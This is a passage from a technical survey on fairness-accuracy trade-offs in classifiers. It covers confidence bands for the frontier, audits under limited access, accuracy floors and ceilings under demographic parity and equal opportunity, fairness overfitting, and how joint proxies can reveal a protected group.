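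1. **Upper limit.** The network's accuracy is at least 80% and its gap is at most 23 points. A classifier this good therefore exists, and the smallest possible gap at 80% accuracy cannot be more than 23 points.
2. **Lower limit.** The network's accuracy is at most 86% and its gap is at least 5 points. Another classifier might have a smaller gap at the same accuracy, so the analyst has to subtract an allowance for the network's own shortfall.
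3. **The whole band.** The analyst repeats both calculations at other penalty weights to get limits at other levels of accuracy.

The upper limit requires no assumption about how well the network was trained, since a bad network only makes the limit looser. The lower limit depends on

$$\Delta(h)=\Phi(h)-\tau(\mathrm{acc}(h)),$$

the amount by which the network's gap exceeds the smallest possible gap at its accuracy. If $\Delta$ were 2 points, no classifier in the model class with at least 86% accuracy could have a gap below 3 points.

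$\Delta$ is unknown, so Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training a few separate models, usually two, at random penalty weights. They set $\Delta$ to the largest amount by which any of these models beats the network on the calibration data, or to zero if none does. They also prove that $\Delta$ shrinks as the training set grows, but the proof applies only to a model with the smallest possible gap on the training data for its accuracy. A network trained with a surrogate penalty may not meet this condition.

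The estimate worked well on the Adult data under equalized odds. Without it, 54% of the separately trained models fell below the lower limit, and with two extra models none did. But on COMPAS, one of the paper's tables puts 80% of the separately trained models below the limit with or without the estimate. This may be a misprint, because the caption of the matching plot describes the network as better than those models. On artificial data with a known frontier, the band contained the whole curve.

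Shi and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a related problem. They study the lowest false negative rate that any rule can reach at each false positive rate. For one group, this curve is the best possible ROC curve flipped vertically. They prove that, without assumptions about the population, no finite sample can reliably determine whether the curve stays above one benchmark or falls below a lower one. In the worst case, the probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Without such assumptions, their test can still show that some rule beats a benchmark by finding one, but ruling out a better rule requires an assumption about what the best rules look like.

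### Judging a model against the band

With the fairness gap on the vertical axis, a model can be in one of three positions:

| Position | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above the band | Another model in the class probably has a smaller gap at the same or higher accuracy |
| Inside the band | Sampling error could explain any shortfall |
| Below the band | The lower limit is probably too high, because the network falls short of the frontier |

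Taufiq and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS. They trained one network, split 2,000 calibration cases at random into two parts, and drew the network's curve on each part. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve had clearly larger gaps than the other, so a reader could have mistaken them for the curves of two methods of different quality. However, both curves lay inside the band. They then trained a second network of the same design for only 20 passes through the data, instead of up to 1,000. Its curve lay above the band, which sampling error could not plausibly explain.

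The tested model's accuracy and gap are also uncertain. In a stricter version of the test, Taufiq and colleagues give each model the highest accuracy and smallest gap that its sampling error allows, and count it as falling short only if this point still lies above the band. Confidence in this verdict is 90% instead of 95%, because both the band and the model's margins could be wrong. The table gives the share of each method's models that fell short, averaged over their experiments.

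| Method | Ordinary test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises predictions that reveal the group | 45% | 20% |
| Post-processing (one published method) | 35% | 23% |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid surrogate | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Penalty with a linear surrogate | 14% | 11% |
| Penalty based on density estimates | 3% | 0% |
| Separate models with the YOTO penalty | 2% | 2% |

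Chance could therefore explain much of the apparent weakness of adversarial training, but most of the shortfall for reductions remains. The columns are not exactly comparable, though. The share of linear-penalty models below the band rose from 1% to 8% under the stricter test, which cannot happen if the band stays the same, so something else must also have changed between the two analyses.

The band's 95% confidence applies to one accuracy level at a time, so an auditor who checks many models against it should expect a greater than 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The band also covers only one model class.

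Organisations often don't know which group each person belongs to. Taufiq and colleagues tested this case on the Adult dataset, with 50 people whose group was known and 2,500 whose group a model guessed. When the guesses were less than 90% accurate, bands that treated them as true often missed the measured curves. To correct for this, the team used the 50 known cases to estimate how much the gap between the guessed groups differs from the gap between the real groups, and added the uncertainty of that estimate to the band. The corrected bands were wider but more reliable.

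### Errors along the whole frontier and how to divide a sample

A planner who wants to see the whole curve before choosing a point needs a guarantee that holds for all the points at once. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove one for linear regression, where a single formula predicts a numerical outcome for both groups. A group's loss is its average squared error, and unfairness is the difference between the two groups' losses. The planner puts a weight $w$ on group $a$'s loss and $1-w$ on group $b$'s. Varying $w$ from 0 to 1 traces the frontier, provided that each group's best formula gives that group a smaller loss than it gives the other.

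A model fitted to a sample will miss the pair of losses that the planner aimed for. Fallah and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest such error over all weights $w$ is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/n_a}+\sqrt{d/n_b}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the two groups' sample sizes. Because the bound covers all weights at once, the planner can choose $w$ after looking at the fitted models. Quadrupling both samples halves the bound, but adding people from only one group soon stops helping. The bound contains a constant that depends on unknown properties of the population, so it shows how fast the error falls but does not give a numerical margin of error.

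For a fixed $w$, they also find the estimator with the smallest expected excess loss in the worst case. If the planner already knows how the features are distributed, and the distribution is the same in both groups, this excess is roughly

$$d\left(\frac{w^2\sigma_a^2}{n_a}+\frac{(1-w)^2\sigma_b^2}{n_b}\right),$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict. The best way to divide a fixed total is in the ratio $w\sigma_a:(1-w)\sigma_b$.

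Suppose the planner weights the groups equally, can sample 900 people, and faces twice as much noise in group $b$ as in group $a$. The best division is 300 people from group $a$ and 600 from group $b$. Taking 450 from each would raise the excess loss by about 11%. If group $b$ makes up a tenth of the population, a representative sample would have 810 people from group $a$ and 90 from group $b$, and the excess loss would be more than four times the minimum.

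The advice changes if the planner must also learn the feature distributions from the sample. This adds an error that grows with the square of the difference between the groups' best formulas, and the bound on this error is smallest when the groups' samples are the same size. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues, the best share of the sample for one group moved from near its weight $w$ towards one half as the formulas diverged. A planner who expects the groups' formulas to differ greatly should therefore sample the groups more evenly, even if one has a larger weight.

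The overall weighted loss can also be small even when errors have shifted from one group to the other. Near the planner's target, this loss changes with the square of the estimation error, while each group's loss changes in direct proportion to it. In a simple version of the model with large samples, each group has a nearly even chance of a smaller loss than the planner intended. The two groups cannot both gain at once, so the planner should check each group's loss as well as the weighted loss. These results are for squared error, but Fallah and colleagues find approximately the same effects in logistic regression.

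Economists have developed related methods. *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) estimates the frontier from the lowest weighted loss at each set of weights and provides methods for measuring the uncertainty. *Testing the fairness-accuracy improvability of algorithms* (Auerbach and colleagues, 2024) tests whether another algorithm could improve on a given one in both fairness and accuracy. Both methods are valid *asymptotically*, meaning their error rates approach the stated level as the sample grows, whereas Hoeffding's margin is valid at any sample size. The 2026 work on selective labels extends this kind of inference to outcomes that are only partly observed, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to.

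### An audit with little data or access

All these tests require a good sample and the means to train competitive models. Someone who challenges an employer's large model in court may have neither but still have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training small models and extrapolating their frontier to the size of the contested model.

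They replace accuracy with *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. They derive an upper bound on the loss of the best models at each fairness gap $\Delta$. Dropping a small error term and writing $u=C_7-\Delta$, the fitted version is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{loss}(\Delta)={}&C_1+\frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}}+\frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}}-C_5\big[C_6\log(1-u)+(1-C_6)\log u\big]\\&+\frac{C_5}{2}\left[\frac{C_6\,u}{1-u}+\frac{(1-C_6)(1-u)}{u}\right].\end{aligned}$$

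Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ the number of training records. Both appear only in terms that do not involve $\Delta$, so a larger model or data set moves the curve down without changing its shape. That makes extrapolation possible:

1. The claimant obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and the values of $N$ and $D$ for the contested model.
2. The claimant trains small models with different fairness penalties and measures each one's loss and gap on the test data.
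3. If the budget allows, the claimant repeats this with other small values of $N$ and $D$.
4. The claimant fits the seven constants to the best of these points. Seven models are the minimum, and more give a better fit.
5. The claimant inserts the contested model's $N$ and $D$ and compares that model with the resulting curve.

Suppose the contested model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 20 points, and the extrapolated curve reaches a loss of 0.40 at a gap of 12 points. The claimant then has evidence that a model of the same size could have performed as well with a gap 8 points smaller. The claimant does not need to see the contested model's parameters or train a model of that size.

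Cen and colleagues call the procedure conservative because the small models probably fall short of their own frontier and the formula is an upper bound on the loss. Both would make the contested model look closer to the frontier than it is. However, this argument fails if the extrapolation is wrong, and the procedure gives no confidence interval for the curve. Cen and colleagues also suggest that a claimant might choose a fitted curve that lies entirely below the measured points, because the true frontier must lie below them. That choice would make the procedure less conservative, since a lower curve makes the contested model look worse.

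The derivation also relies on strong assumptions. The features must be independent of the protected attribute, which rules out proxies. Belonging to one group rather than the other must shift the log-odds of a positive label by the same amount for everyone. The best models must differ from the ideal prediction by the same amount no matter how the training data are tilted to produce a given gap, and their average scores must be off by the same amount in both groups.

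Cen and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in an experiment with 10,000 artificial records, in which two of the 20 features determined the group. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. One set of constants matched the frontiers of the different model sizes fairly well, but so did many others. Curves that agree for small models can diverge for a large one, so a claimant should report the range of results from all the constants that fit. Cen and colleagues have not tested the procedure on real data.

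The fairness measure may not match the one in dispute either. The formula uses the difference between the groups' average scores, while a complaint about hiring usually concerns who was selected. As with the surrogate penalties, a smaller gap in average scores does not guarantee a smaller gap in hiring.

The procedure can therefore support a claim that a better model probably exists, but it does not produce that model. It also cannot show that a contested model on the extrapolated curve reaches the true frontier, because the true frontier may be lower. Cen and colleagues suggest that a claimant could use the result to support a renewed request for data or model access that a court had initially refused. With that access, the claimant could train an alternative model and measure its selection rates on fresh test data.

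## Reading the accuracy at perfect fairness

The accuracy at perfect fairness is the height of the frontier where the gap is zero. In the two-score population described earlier, the group-aware curve under demographic parity falls from 86% accuracy at a gap of 40 points to 74% at no gap. The rule that achieves 74% selects every high scorer and two thirds of group 0's low scorers. An organisation can use that rule as a baseline for any other model. For example, a model with 73% accuracy and a gap of 15 points is a poor choice, because the baseline is more accurate and has no gap. To judge whether 74% is a good result, a reader needs to know how low and how high the accuracy at zero gap could have been.

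### The floor

A classifier that makes the same decision about everyone has no gap in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. There are two such classifiers, "select everyone" and "refuse everyone", and the better one is right as often as the more common label occurs. The end of the curve can therefore never lie below

$$\max\{\Pr(Y{=}0),\ \Pr(Y{=}1)\}.$$

*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) calls this floor the trivial accuracy. In the two-score population, it is 62%, because 620 of the 1,000 people have a positive label.

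If the frontier ends at the accuracy floor, perfect fairness was possible only by giving up prediction entirely. Pinzón and colleagues give an example under equal opportunity, shown here for 800 people.

| Group | Feature | People | Share with a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 80% |

Selecting everyone gives the correct decision for 520 people, or 65%. The most accurate rule refuses the 300 people in the first row, which adds 30 correct decisions and raises accuracy to 68.75%. But the true positive rate is then 36% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. Lowering group 1's rate to 36% would lose about 137 correct decisions, more than the 30 gained. Refusing only some of the 300 reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so selecting everyone is the most accurate fair rule.

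This classifier receives the group as an input, so a missing attribute does not explain the result. Pinzón and colleagues prove that such populations exist for any features with at least two possible values. The features cannot fully determine the label in these populations. If they did, a perfect predictor would satisfy equal opportunity. Equalized odds includes equal opportunity, so accuracy at perfect fairness is also at the floor under equalized odds.

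The two-score population also ends at its floor if the organisation will not use a lottery.

Few researchers report the floor, which is the accuracy of a constant classifier. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found that 254 of 308 experiments compared a fairness method with the original model, but only four publications compared one with a constant classifier.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the constant classifier in a stricter check called Fairea, which Hort and colleagues devised. Fairea replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the more common label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. This traces a line from the original model to the constant classifier. Anyone can reach that line without designing a fairness method, so a useful method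 should lie above it. In the two-score population, the line passes through 74% accuracy at a gap of 20 points, while the frontier reaches 74% with no gap.

The guaranteed minimum accuracy is lower for some other fairness measures. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses *accuracy parity*, which requires equal error rates in both groups. Selecting everyone in the two-score population violates accuracy parity because it misclassifies 24% of group 1 and 52% of group 0. A coin toss satisfies it, with an error rate of 50% in each group, so the guaranteed minimum is 50% instead of 62%.

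### The ceiling under demographic parity

When base rates differ, demographic parity limits accuracy even for someone who knows every label. Let $p_a$ be the base rate in group $a$, $e_a$ the error rate there, and $s$ the selection rate that both groups share. If $s$ is above $p_a$, the classifier selects more people than have positive labels, and the excess must be errors. If $s$ is below $p_a$, it must refuse some people with positive labels. Either way, $e_a \ge |p_a - s|$, and adding the two groups gives

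$$e_1+e_0 \;\ge\; |p_1-s|+|s-p_0| \;\ge\; |p_1-p_0| .$$

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates.

The base rates in the two-score population are 76% and 48%, so the error rates add up to at least 28 points. With equal-sized groups, the overall error rate is the average of the two, at least 14%, and accuracy cannot exceed 86%. Someone with perfect knowledge could reach this ceiling by selecting everyone with a positive label and 140 people in group 0 with a negative one. (The most accurate rule based on the scores also has 86% accuracy, but that is a coincidence.)

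The result is a lower bound on the sum of the groups' error rates, and it applies only under demographic parity. Little and colleagues summarise it as a lower bound on the error of any fair classifier. That would cap accuracy here at 72%, but the fair rule above reaches 74%.

Group sizes change the maximum overall accuracy but not the bound on the groups' error rates. If group 0 made up 20% of the population, the perfectly informed rule could make all its errors there. It would be wrong for 28% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, giving an overall accuracy of 94.4%. Whatever the group sizes, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 14% here.

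Allowing a gap of $\delta$ raises the maximum accuracy, because the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least $|p_1-p_0|-\delta$ instead of $|p_1-p_0|$. With equal-sized groups, a permitted gap of 10 points allows up to 91% accuracy. A permitted gap of 28 points removes the limit, because a perfect predictor has exactly that gap.

The floor and the ceiling can be equal. If the two groups are the same size, and everyone in one group has a positive label while nobody in the other does, both are 50%. Accuracy at perfect fairness must then be 50%, whatever the features.

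The ceiling is usually well above what a real classifier can reach. In the census income data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income, and men made up 67.3% of the sample. The ceiling is therefore 93.6%, but their neural network had 84.3% accuracy even with no fairness requirement. Weak features limited accuracy more than the difference in base rates did.

### Cost, surviving share and slope

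Three readings relate the end to the rest of the curve. For the group-aware curve they are:

- **The cost of fairness:** 86 − 74 = 12 points.
- **The surviving share:** the part of the gain over the floor that remains at perfect fairness. The unconstrained rule is 24 points above the floor and the fair rule 12 points above it, so half the gain survives.
- **The slope near zero:** the accuracy regained for each point of gap permitted, starting from perfect fairness. Here it is 0.3 points.

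Which curve is better can depend on the reading used. In the table, curve A is the group-aware curve. Curves B and C are made-up results for classifiers that use other features of the same 1,000 people, so the floor is 62% for all three. Curve B is straight. Curve C rises from 76% to 79% as the gap grows from zero to two points, then more slowly to 86%.

| Curve | Best accuracy, and its gap | Accuracy at perfect fairness | Cost of fairness | Surviving share | Slope near zero |
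|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86%, 40 points | 74% | 12 points | 50% | 0.3 |
| B | 68%, 10 points | 64% | 4 points | 33% | 0.4 |
| C | 86%, 40 points | 76% | 10 points | 58% | 1.5 |

Curve B loses the least accuracy, curve C has the largest surviving share, and curve A has the gentlest slope. But at every fairness gap, C is at least as accurate as the other two, and B is the least accurate.

B looks better when judged by the accuracy lost to perfect fairness, because a weak classifier has little accuracy to lose. This loss can also grow when a classifier improves. Perfect knowledge of the labels would raise accuracy at perfect fairness from 74% to 86%, but it would also raise the best unconstrained accuracy to 100%, so the loss would grow from 12 points to 14. In Pinzón and colleagues' example, the loss is under 4 points, but that is the entire gain over the floor.

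The surviving share corrects for this, but it can fall when a curve improves. If curve C's best accuracy rose to 92% and its end stayed at 76%, its share would fall from 58% to 47%, below A's, although C would be no less accurate at any gap. The share is also unreliable when the unconstrained model is only slightly more accurate than the floor. If that lead is 4 points, a one-point error in measuring the end changes the share by 25 percentage points.

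The slope is more useful for choosing a tolerance than for ranking curves. A steep slope means that closing the last part of the gap lowers accuracy a lot. An organisation that must reach zero exactly has to accept that loss, but one that may keep a small gap can avoid much of it.

Because real curves often cross, Little and colleagues propose comparing the area under them, which gives an average accuracy over many gaps. For curve A, the average over all gaps from 0 to 100 points is 83.6%, but the curve is flat beyond 40 points, which is most of that range. They therefore let the analyst give more weight to the gaps that matter. Counting only gaps of up to 20 points lowers the average to 77%. Little and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences meet some standard assumptions from economics, some choice of weights will rank curves as that person would. The analyst must still choose the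 weights, and two people with different weights may rank the same curves differently.

### Common misreadings

**Omitting the protected attribute does not make a classifier perfectly fair.** The most accurate rule in the two-score population selects high scorers without using the group, so deleting the attribute would leave its 40-point gap unchanged. The fair rule with 74% accuracy does need the group, because it gives some low scorers in group 0 a decision that low scorers in group 1 never get. A classifier that uses only the score would have to treat high and low scorers alike to close the gap, which lowers accuracy to 62%. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained without the attribute were about as unfair as before.

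Accuracy at perfect fairness is measured by imposing equal selection rates on today's population and scoring the results against today's labels, so it does not show how accurate a classifier would be in an unbiased world. If group 0 had the same share of high scorers as group 1, and scores predicted the label as well as they do now, selecting the high scorers would be 88% accurate with no gap in selection rates. If group 1 instead had group 0's share, accuracy would be 84%, again with no gap. Both figures are well above the 74% for today's population at perfect fairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) points out that biased labels would also distort the measured accuracy and gap.

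**The same accuracy can be good on one data set and useless on another.** Chen and colleagues list how common the majority label is in five standard data sets. A classifier that always predicts this label has an accuracy equal to the label's share of the data, and no fairness gap. The last column compares that baseline with a classifier that has 80% accuracy and no gap.

| Data set | Predicted outcome | Floor | An accuracy of 80% is |
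|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 54.5% | 25.5 points above |
| German credit | Good credit | 70.0% | 10.0 points above |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 75.2% | 4.8 points above |
| Medical survey | High use of health care | 82.8% | 2.8 points below |
| Bank marketing | Taking out a term deposit | 87.3% | 7.3 points below |

On the last two data sets, a constant classifier would be more accurate and just as fair. Subtracting the floor makes the numbers easier to interpret, but the data sets still differ in their features, base rates and label quality. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites projects in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in their existing data. A large loss of accuracy from making lending decisions fair is therefore weak evidence about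 what to expect in property tax.

**Accuracy at perfect fairness is not comparable across fairness measures.** In the two-score population, it is 79.3% under equal opportunity and 74% under demographic parity. Demographic parity caps accuracy at 86%, while equal opportunity imposes no cap. The 5.3-point difference reflects the different changes that the two rules require in decisions about people, and is not evidence that equal opportunity is the better definition of fairness for the decision at hand.

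### Why zero in training is not zero in use

Suppose a developer has a sample of 500 people from each group, with continuous scores, and sets each group's threshold to select exactly 80% of its sample. The gap in selection rates is zero in the sample, but in the population each threshold will select slightly more or less than 80%, and the true gap will average about 2 percentage points. If the developer then tests the rule on another 500 people from each group, the measured gap will average almost 3 points.

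Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, observed the same thing with numerical predictions, such as incomes. Across 6,000 fits, their method exceeded the chosen limit on the calibration data by at most about $10^{-14}$. On new data, a gap could remain even when the limit was zero.

Setting two thresholds carries little risk of overfitting, since the developer fits only one number per group. A neural network has many more parameters and can fit chance patterns in its training data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on the COMPAS data in the ordinary way and with three fairness penalties. In every case the gap between men and women was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. Some fairness penalties increased this difference, sometimes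 doubling it.

Laakom and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the demographic parity gap can grow, on average, between training and new data. It is larger when the trained model depends more on the particular people in its training set. It also contains the term

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of people from each group. For a fixed total, this is smallest when the groups are equally represented. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. For the training gap to be a reliable guide, the model's dependence on its sample must grow more slowly than the sample itself, and neither group may be a vanishing share of the population.

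Only a constant classifier is certain to have a gap of exactly zero in every sample. An exact zero in a table of test results is therefore a reason to check whether the model gives everyone the same prediction.

### What a small tolerance recovers

Each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, so a tolerance that allows a given fraction of the original gap recovers at least that fraction of the accuracy lost at perfect fairness. Curve A is straight, so it recovers exactly that fraction. A tolerance of 4 points out of 40 recovers 1.2 of the 12 points lost. On curve C, a tolerance of 2 points recovers 3 of the 10 points lost.

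The benefit can be larger for numerical predictions. Wang, Zhang and Wong match people who hold the same rank in different groups and measure the gap by the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. If accuracy is measured by squared error and there are two groups, the best adjustment shrinks all these differences by the same factor. The added error is proportional to the square of the share of the gap closed, so closing half the gap adds only a quarter of the error that closing all of it would. Their simulations came close to this. In one, closing almost half the gap on new data added about a quarter as much error as setting the allowed gap to zero.

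An estimated curve can be steeper at the end than the true curve. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the census income data with a penalty that grew when a second network could predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 points |
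| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 points |

Compared with ordinary training, a penalty weight of 5 closed 15.7 points of the gap and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 closed another 0.4 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, to 79.9%. An analyst could get the same 2.8-point gap with about 82% accuracy by using the weight-5 model for a random seven eighths of people and refusing everyone else. Most of the steep drop in accuracy near a gap of zero therefore came from the training method, and a reader who attributed it all to fairness would overestimate how much accuracy must be given up.

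Sampling error is another reason to allow a small gap. In the example with 500 people per group, aiming for a gap of 2 points instead of zero would raise the average true gap only from about 2.0 to 2.6 points, because chance produces much of the gap anyway. On a curve with a slope of 0.3, this would recover 0.6 points of accuracy. But if a regulator sets a firm limit, the developer should aim below it in training, because the gap may be larger on new people.

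## How several features together reveal the group

Companies that want to keep proxies out of a classifier often check its features one at a time. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites interviews in which lenders described searching for variables highly correlated with race or sex and keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Such a list can miss a *joint proxy*, a set of features that together reveal the protected attribute more than any one of them does. Deleting one flagged feature from such a set also sometimes widens the disparity between groups.

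### Two features that reveal nothing separately

In an example with 1,000 people, 500 in each group, a fair coin toss sets each person's feature $U$. A second feature, $V$, equals $U$ for everyone in group 1 and is the opposite of $U$ for everyone in group 0.

| Values | People in group 1 | People in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $U=0$, $V=0$ | 250 | 0 |
| $U=1$, $V=1$ | 250 | 0 |
| $U=0$, $V=1$ | 0 | 250 |
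| $U=1$, $V=0$ | 0 | 250 |

$U$ and $V$ are each 1 for half of each group, so each feature has zero correlation with the group and doesn't help predict it on its own. Together they identify everyone's group, because the two values match in one group and differ in the other.

Even a very simple model can use $U$ and $V$ together to treat the groups differently. The sum $U+V$ averages 1 in both groups, so it also has zero correlation with the group. But the sum is either 0 or 2 in group 1 and always 1 in group 0. A rule that selects everyone with a sum above 1.5 selects half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points.

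Real features rarely combine so neatly. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a milder example, in which the language a person speaks at home is much stronger evidence of being an immigrant when the country is also known. Speaking Portuguese is weak evidence by itself, but a Portuguese speaker in Norway is probably an immigrant.

In *redundant encoding*, a more familiar pattern, many features each carry some information about the group. Suppose 25 yes-or-no features each match a person's group 60% of the time, independently of one another. Each has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group, but a majority vote of all 25 identifies the right group for about 85% of people. Deleting any one feature lowers that to 84%, whereas deleting $U$ or $V$ destroys their joint proxy.

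### A proxy made of 58 inputs

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, looked for joint proxies inside a fitted model. Their method applies to linear regression models, $\hat Y = \beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_nX_n$. A *component* of the model keeps some fraction of each term, from none to all of it:

$$P=\alpha_1\beta_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le 1 .$$

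They measure each component in two ways:

$$\text{association}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,A)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(A)},\qquad \text{influence}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)} .$$

The association of a component $P$ is its squared correlation with the protected attribute $A$, so it runs from 0 to 1. Influence measures how much the component moves the prediction. If an auditor replaced each person's value of $P$ with that of a randomly chosen person, the average squared change in the prediction would be proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(P)$. A component counts as a proxy if its association and influence both reach thresholds the auditor has chosen.

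A model has infinitely many components, so checking them one by one is impossible. Yeom and colleagues instead treat each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. The smaller the angle between a component's arrow and the line through the arrow for $A$, the stronger the association. The most influential proxy is then the component with the longest arrow within a cone around that line. Their algorithm took less than a second on each data set.

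They tested it on the Communities and Crimes data, which combine 1990 census figures with 1995 FBI crime statistics for 1,994 American communities. They dropped the variables that directly measure race and those with missing values, then trained a regression on the remaining 90 to predict the violent crime rate. The protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents.

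The single input most strongly associated with race had an association of 0.73. A component built from 58 of the 90 inputs had an association of at least 0.85. The corresponding ordinary correlations are 0.85 for the single input and at least 0.92 for the component. The component's influence was 0.34, meaning that it varied 0.34 times as much as the prediction. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. It could vary more than the prediction because other inputs cancelled most of its variation.

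Yeom and colleagues also considered cases where an organisation has a good reason to use one particular input. They exempted that input and searched the others for proxies. In the crime data, exempting any one variable made little difference, because related variables still formed proxies that were nearly as strong. Deleting one variable and retraining would probably fail for the same reason.

The result was different for an eight-input model that imitated the Chicago police's scores for the risk of involvement in a shooting. Every component's association with race was below 0.07. Exempting gang membership, the input most associated with race, brought the strongest remaining association below 0.033. Handling variables one at a time worked reasonably well because one variable accounted for much of the proxy.

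Exempting one input creates a further problem, because combining it with an input that has no association with the protected attribute $A$ can produce a stronger association. Suppose $X_2$ is uncorrelated with $A$ but has the same variance, and $X_1=A-X_2$. Then $X_1$ has an association of 0.5 and $X_2$ has none, but their sum is exactly $A$. The method therefore does not exempt a component that is much more strongly associated with $A$ than the exempt input is.

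The method detects only linear relationships. Every component made from $U$ and $V$ has zero association with the group, so the method would detect no proxy, even though thresholding the same predictions could still produce the 50-point gap described above.

### Why deleting one proxy can widen a disparity

In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) deleted one of two proxies in an experiment with artificial data. Each person has three features with values of $-1$ or $1$, and the third is unrelated to the group. The table shows how common each combination of the first two is.

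| $X_1$, $X_2$ | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$, $-1$ | 60% | 5% | Almost always positive |
| $1$, $-1$ | 25% | 20% | Almost always negative |
| $1$, $1$ | 15% | 75% | Almost always positive |

They measured disparity by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the average predicted probabilities of a positive label in the two groups, it is

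$$p_0\log\frac{p_0}{p_1}+(1-p_0)\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}.$$

The measure is zero when the averages are equal. Wang, Ustun and Calmon report it as a percentage, but it is not a gap in percentage points. For instance, averages of 65% and 89% are 24 points apart but give a divergence of about 20%.

Researchers trained a logistic regression on 50,000 cases and found a disparity of 14.0%. When they deleted $X_1$ and retrained the model, the disparity rose to 24.8%. They say that $X_1$ and $X_2$ form a joint proxy, so removing one of them could not reduce discrimination. That explains why the disparity persisted, but not why it increased.

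The growth occurs because the label depends on both features together. The label is almost always positive when $X_1$ and $X_2$ match, which happens for 75% of group 0 and 80% of group 1. A model with both features can learn this and give the two groups similar predictions. Without $X_1$, the model must rely on $X_2$, which is 1 for only 15% of group 0 but for 75% of group 1. Most people in group 0 have a positive label and $X_2=-1$, and the model can no longer tell them apart from people with a negative label.

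With groups of equal size, the exact probabilities for this design give a disparity of about 0.7% before the deletion and 21% after it. The reported starting figure of 14.0% is therefore hard to reproduce, but the disparity rises in both the reported and the calculated figures. The best guess of a person's group is right 80% of the time with $X_2$ alone, the same as with both features, so the deletion did not hide the group. It did remove the information that the model used to correct for the group difference in $X_2$.

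The effect of this change on decisions depends on the threshold. With the exact probabilities, selecting everyone above 60% gives a demographic parity gap of 5 percentage points before the deletion and 60 after it. At a threshold of 50%, the reduced model selects everybody, which eliminates the gap but makes the model useless as a classifier. The deletion can therefore change accuracy and fairness, and so shift the frontier.

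Deleting a feature does sometimes help. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most correlated with marital status from the Adult census data, a logistic regression's disparities fell sharply. On a second census data set, where the features reveal race only weakly, the same step hardly changed them. The correlation alone does not show how much a deletion will change the disparities, so an organisation has to retrain the model and measure the result.

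### Why coefficients are poor evidence

An auditor might try to detect proxy use from the size of a feature's coefficient by training the model twice, first without the protected attribute and then with it. If the coefficient on a suspect feature shrinks when the attribute is included, the auditor concludes that the feature was a proxy for the attribute.

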